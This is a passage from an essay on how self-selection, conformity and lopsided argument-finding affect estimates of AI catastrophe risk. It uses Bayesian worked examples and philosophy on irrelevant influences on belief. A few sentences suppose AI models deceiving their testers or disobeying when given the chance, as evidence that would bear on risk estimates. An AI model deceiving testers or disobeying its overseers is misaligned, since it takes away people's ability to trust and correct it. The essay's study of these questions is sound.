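The ten-step example assumes that rejecting one step means rejecting the conclusion. Many pessimists would dispute this, because they think AI could lead to catastrophe in several ways, and ruling out one doesn't rule out the others. But people can lose patience with a subject after hearing one bad argument, even if the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

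It also assumes that people who accept one step are no more likely than others to accept the next, which seems unrealistic. Suppose instead that half the people accept each step 95% of the time and the other half 65% of the time, which keeps the average at 80%. About 31% then accept the whole case, and 98% of those come from the more accepting half. None of them needs to have worried about AI beforehand. If they all started at 1%, a study of prior leaning would find nothing, and their change of view would count as persuasion before entry, but the field would still consist almost entirely of people who readily accept arguments of this kind.

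None of this shows that the believers are wrong, since most readers would also stop following a correct but difficult proof. Noosphere89 points out that in some fields a few people are far more able than everyone else. A small group with an extreme view might then be the only people who have understood the evidence, or they might be the few who got through the filter because they misjudged the evidence. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which.

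An exchange that Noosphere89 reproduces also argues that a bad early step can protect later ones from criticism. If only 20% of 1,000 people accepted the first step instead of 80%, 200 would hear the second and 40 would reject it, rather than 160. Every later step would have a quarter as many informed critics without being any better. The exchange compares this to scam letters so implausible that only gullible people reply. A movement could end up with such a step without anyone planning it, however.

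In a comment on the post, Raemon defended a common reason for trusting the pessimists. Raemon had been slow to accept the case for AI risk, knowing that clever arguments can persuade people of false things. Over four years, Raemon read the critics' replies and found that many didn't seem to understand or address the main points. Noosphere89 agreed that bad criticism is some evidence for the pessimists, but thought the filter limits how much. That seems right, because in the ten-step example believers accept every step and so will think the critics are wrong. They will also find the critics badly informed, because most critics stopped listening early.

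Better-informed critics would provide a fairer test. The sceptical forecasters whom Rosenberg and colleagues recruited come close, since they could describe the case for concern much as its supporters did and still rejected it. So people who are given a reason to keep listening can hear much of the case without accepting it. But these forecasters were sceptics from the start, so they can't show how many ordinary listeners the case would persuade.

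### Who goes looking for arguments

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who put the risk of AI catastrophe by 2070 at around 10%, has argued that the arguments about AI risk pass through a filter similar to the one Trammell describes for the audience. He wrote that a small and clever community has spent years finding and spreading reasons to fear AI, and that no community has put the same effort into reasons not to.

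One of Sempere's fellow forecasters compared the debate over AI risk to Christian apologetics, where full-time defenders of the faith far outnumber full-time opponents. Someone who hears the case for AI risk and thinks the chance is one in a million will rarely make a career of saying so. If pressed for a reason, that person will probably offer a weak objection that the other side can already answer, though several years of full-time work might make the objection much stronger. The forecaster admitted that the side with the longer list of rebuttals can also be right, as the defenders of evolution were when they compiled answers to creationists.

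Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, replied that the debate is old enough for the imbalance to matter little. He argued that even if ten times as much effort goes into finding reasons for worry, this makes less difference to the thousandth argument than to the tenth. He would be right if both sides had worked long enough to find most of their good arguments. Suppose each side has 20 good arguments to find, and each person-year of work finds a tenth of those that remain. After 30 person-years on one side and three on the other, the first side has found about 19 and the second about five. After 300 and 30 person-years, the totals are about 20 and 19.

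The disagreement then depends on how often the search has to start again. Sempere noted that many of the classic arguments were about machines quite unlike today's AI systems, and he wasn't sure which arguments still applied. If each change in the technology raises new questions, the side with more people will keep getting ahead before the other side catches up.

Sempere also said that no institute pays anyone to argue that MIRI is wrong. Bensinger pointed to a list he had published of reasons to be less worried. Another participant answered that one such post counted for little compared with everything else MIRI had written. Bensinger replied that if the danger is real, honest people will also write many arguments for it, so the number of arguments can't show that anyone left out the other side. A critic has to show that something other than the evidence led these people to their conclusion.

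Bensinger thought MIRI's history suggested the opposite. The organisation originally set out to bring about AGI as fast as possible, and Eliezer Yudkowsky became alarmed only after he looked harder at his assumption that it would go well. The investor Peter Thiel, an early donor, liked MIRI's optimism about technology and stopped giving when he found it too gloomy. This is reasonable evidence that money didn't cause Yudkowsky's change of mind, but weaker evidence about people who joined later, when MIRI's views were well known. Bensinger also thought that the most important bias in the wider debate favours low estimates of the risk, because machine-learning researchers greatly outnumber people who work on AI catastrophe and have financial and social reasons to call their own field safe.

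Sempere replied that he wasn't accusing anyone of hiding arguments. He thought honest people could collectively produce a lopsided set of arguments, and gave the many medieval proofs of God as an example. He said experiments, mathematical proofs and very compelling arguments could still change his mind, but he gave less weight to vaguer ones. This is sensible, because a lopsided search matters much more when readers have to judge whether an argument is plausible than when they can check a result for themselves.

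Some filtering hides reasons for worry. Anyone who discovered an easy way to build a lethal AI would have a strong argument for a high risk estimate, but also a good reason not to publish it, because others could use the method.

### Selection on both sides of the gap

When worried researchers move into alignment, they also lower the average risk estimate in the field they leave. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 AI researchers put the risk at 5% and 100 put it at 40%, for an average of 8.5%. If half of the worried group then moves to alignment, the new field averages 40% and the remaining 950 researchers average 6.8%. The two averages differ by 33 points although nobody has changed their mind, and neither matches the original 8.5%.

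Critics who treat the remaining AI researchers as a neutral benchmark therefore make a smaller version of the mistake they see in the pessimists. The distortion is slight because the profession is large, but it could be much larger in a small group such as expert forecasters. If 80 of 100 forecasters put the risk at 1% and the other 20 put it at 40%, the average is 8.8%. If 15 of the worried forecasters leave to work on AI safety, the average of the remaining 85 falls to 3.3%. Nobody seems to know how many forecasters have made that move.

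Averaging the two groups in proportion to their size would undo this kind of selection. In the first example, 50 people at 40% and 950 at 6.8% average 8.5% again. But this average gives someone who has never considered the question the same weight as someone who has studied it for years, so it measures the profession's opinion better than it measures the danger.

Readers add another layer of selection when they decide whose estimates deserve attention. Listening only to people who have shown that they can think seriously about strange futures seems reasonable, but it would exclude sensible people who looked briefly at AI catastrophe, judged it unlikely or impossible to influence, and moved on to other work without producing any such evidence. By the same reasoning, an expert on tax policy could dismiss an alignment researcher for never having shown any ability to think about tax.

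Both sides can also be accused of self-interest. Safety researchers might exaggerate the danger to protect their jobs, and AI developers might play it down to protect their profits. Someone who makes only one of these accusations needs evidence that the side they accuse has the stronger motive.

### What agreement and persuasion are worth as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, gives a way to work out how much any of these observations should count. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by a single number:

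**new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)**

Here, the case for AI catastrophe counts as sound if a careful judge with unlimited time would accept it. If nobody could join the alignment field without already being worried, the chance that a given member is worried would be 100% whether or not the case is sound. Learning that a member is worried would therefore not change the odds that the case is sound, and neither would learning that a thousand members are.

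The real field is less strict than this. Adam Gleave supported safety work while finding the traditional arguments unconvincing. Researchers who joined without much worry are more informative than the rest, because their views could have moved in either direction. Such an entry requirement also sets only a minimum. If everyone had to start at 5% or more, that would explain why none of the 59 safety leaders gave 1%, but not why their median was 25% rather than 10%.

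It would also help to know how many people heard the case and gave up. In the ten-step example, a slightly better case that 85% of those remaining accepted at each step would persuade about 20% of the people who started, nearly twice as many as before. But we couldn't tell from the number of believers alone which case people had heard, because 107 believers could be what remains of 1,000 people who heard the weaker case or of about 545 who heard the stronger one.

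People exposed to the case at random differ because what they already believed did not affect whether they heard it. Suppose a sound case would persuade 30% of them and an unsound one 10%. Each person who is persuaded then multiplies the odds that the case is sound by 3 (0.30 ÷ 0.10). Each person who is not persuaded multiplies those odds by about 0.78 (0.70 ÷ 0.90), which counts slightly against the case.

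| Persuaded, out of 20 people (invented) | Combined effect on the odds that the case is sound |
|---|---|
| 2 | Divides them by about 10 |
| 3 | Divides them by about 2.7 |
| 4 | Multiplies them by about 1.5 |
| 6 | Multiplies them by about 22 |

Even a case that persuades only 4 people out of 20 gains a little support here, because an unsound one would probably have persuaded fewer. The break-even point is a little under 19% persuaded. The result could therefore be good evidence for the pessimists even if most experts remained unconvinced.

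The calculation requires people to make up their own minds. If five people are persuaded independently, each multiplies the odds by 3, for a combined factor of 243. If one of them works it out and the other four take her word for it, the combined factor is only 3. Alignment researchers read the same books and talk to one another, so the number of independent judgements is smaller than the number of researchers who agree.

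The rates at which sound and unsound cases persuade people matter even more, and nobody knows what they are. If an unsound case would persuade 25% of people instead of 10%, each convert would multiply the odds by only 1.2. AI Impacts' dummy argument about music production got high ratings, which suggests that weak arguments can appeal to people. So we can't tell whether Soares was right from the people who raised their estimates at Harvard, even if we ignore that they chose to attend. Investigators could roughly estimate the rates by giving experts equally long cases for old technical predictions whose outcomes they don't know, then counting how often they are persuaded by the cases for predictions that came true and by the cases for those that didn't.

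### When change on the job supports the pessimists

If alignment researchers grew more worried after they entered the field, supporters could argue that working closely with AI systems had taught them something. But their increased worry is evidence of danger only if it would have been less likely had the danger been small. New colleagues, and careers that depend on the subject's importance, could have raised their estimates of the risk either way.

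Suppose half of all new researchers adopt their colleagues' opinions and become more worried whatever the evidence shows. The other half respond to what they see at work, and 60% of them become more worried if the danger is serious, compared with 20% if it isn't. Overall, 80% of new researchers become more worried if the danger is serious and 60% if it isn't. Learning that a new researcher has become more worried should then multiply our odds of serious danger by 0.80 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.3. If all of them responded to the evidence, the factor would be 0.60 ÷ 0.20, or 3.

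Someone who resists the drift provides stronger evidence than someone who follows it. In this example, 20% of researchers don't become more worried if the danger is serious and 40% don't if it isn't, so each such researcher halves the odds that the danger is serious. Alex Turner, who became more optimistic after re-examining arguments he had once accepted, might deserve more weight than a colleague who followed the usual path. An engineer who became alarmed while working among people who thought AI safety was nonsense would deserve extra weight for the same reason. But one optimist proves little, since 20% of researchers in the example resist the drift even if the danger is serious.

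Several observations would help distinguish learning from conformity. A researcher who responds to evidence should change her estimate when particular results arrive, not when she joins a more pessimistic team. If she becomes more worried when a model deceives its testers, she should become less worried when a model that could have deceived them doesn't. Outsiders with no stake in the field should update in the same direction when they see the same results. If only people with alignment jobs find a result alarming, either they understand it better or their position affects how they interpret it. Asking both groups to predict the next result would help show which explanation is right.

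However, accurate predictions about AI's abilities only indirectly support a high risk estimate. A researcher can be right that AI will soon do most scientific work and wrong that people will lose control of it. The predictions that bear on alignment are about how AI systems behave when they have a chance to disobey and how well their developers respond.

### Why early worry can still be right

Self-selection doesn't show that the pessimists are wrong, either. A geologist who notices that a mountain is swelling may take a job at the observatory that monitors it, where all her colleagues may have been just as worried when they applied. Their agreement adds no evidence beyond the measurements that worried them, but it doesn't make those measurements wrong.

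Some alignment researchers may resemble this geologist. A study that began on Max Nadeau's first day at work would attribute his worry to selection, since he formed it in high school. But the median forecast among AI researchers now also puts human-level AI within his lifetime, so he may have been early on that point. Whether he was right that somebody needed to make sure it went well depends on how dangerous it is, not on when he first thought of it.

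The essay *The Genetic Fallacy* distinguishes what first caused a belief from what supports it now. The chemist August Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but chemists have since had much better reasons to believe in it. Origins do matter when we can't check a claim ourselves. Few people can verify a move by the chess computer Deep Blue, so they trust it because of what they know about the program. Similarly, readers who rely on alignment researchers' risk estimates need to know a good deal about how those researchers came to believe the arguments for AI catastrophe, while readers who can assess the arguments themselves have less need to know.

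### When a belief's origin should lower confidence

Researchers themselves face a harder question, because the accident that led them to a belief may also affect how they judge the case for it now. The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961, more or less on a whim. He later realised that philosophers of his generation from Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while those from Harvard tended to reject it. The distinction separates sentences that are true by meaning alone, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", from those whose truth depends on the world. Students at both places knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, but could see that he would probably have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard.

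Cohen found this disturbing, and philosophers disagree about whether he should have. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) discusses several attempts to explain the worry away. On Ronald Dworkin's view, Cohen could count himself lucky to have studied where people taught the truth. Roger White, in *You just believe that because*, argues that the problem is disagreement, and that Cohen's education matters only because it draws attention to equally capable people who think otherwise.

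Vavova answers Dworkin with a thought experiment. You watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for sick elderly people, and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell you that half the participants saw hidden images that made them misread the data, but not which half. You can't reasonably reply that since pet therapy does work, you must have been in the half that didn't see the images, because the images might have distorted your view of the data.

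She replies to White that an influence can be troubling even if nobody disagrees. A dictator who brainwashed an entire country would leave no dissenters, but the citizens would still have reason to doubt their beliefs if they found out. Disagreement and suspicious origins are both ways of learning that you may have made a mistake.

Vavova concludes that people should revise their confidence in a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or the arguments for it. Whether their confidence should rise, fall or stay the same depends on details such as how the influence has distorted their judgement. The mere possibility of error isn't enough. White had warned that if people needed independent proof of their own reliability before trusting any belief, they would end up doubting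 everything, since nobody can prove that all their beliefs are reliable without relying on some of them. Vavova's rule avoids this because it requires revision only when people have good reason to suspect a mistake.

Under the rule, how confident Cohen should have been depends on what he knew about the two universities. He thought them equally good places to learn philosophy, yet their students reached opposite conclusions from the same arguments. At least one university was therefore leading students to the wrong conclusion, and it could easily have been his, so he should have been less confident. He could have kept his view if he had known that Harvard's professors were so charismatic that students copied their opinions, while Oxford's were dull. That would be a reason to trust Oxford more that doesn't depend on whether the distinction is sound.

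Miriam Schoenfield argues, in an abstract listed in PhilArchive's *Results for 'Irrelevant Influences'*, that the same evidence can sometimes rationally support more than one opinion, and that some worries about where an opinion came from then disappear. Evidence about AI catastrophe is thin enough that estimates of 5% and 30% might both be reasonable. Vavova replies that people can still break their own standards. An alignment researcher who believes in weighing both sides equally, but finds that she has read twenty books by pessimists and none by sceptics, has a reason to doubt her 30% estimate even if someone else could reasonably hold it.

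Suppose a machine learning student has offers from an alignment group and a medical-imaging laboratory, and chooses the alignment group because she prefers its city. She comes to estimate the risk at 30%, while equally able students who went to the imaging laboratory average 8%. If she has no independent reason to think that either place improves people's judgement about AI risk, her estimate partly reflects a preference about where to live, and she should move towards the other students' view. Vavova gives no formula for how far, but weighting the two estimates equally would take her to 19%.

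Her work may give her such a reason. If she spends her days testing whether models deceive people and the imaging students never see such tests, she is better informed, and she can recognise this without assuming that the risk is high. But she must also count anything about her position that makes her judgement worse, such as colleagues who mock sceptics. If on balance she trusts the alignment group's judgement three times as much as the laboratory's, weighting the estimates 3 to 1 gives 24.5%. An imaging student who knew the same facts and weighed them the same way should raise her estimate from 8% to 24.5%.
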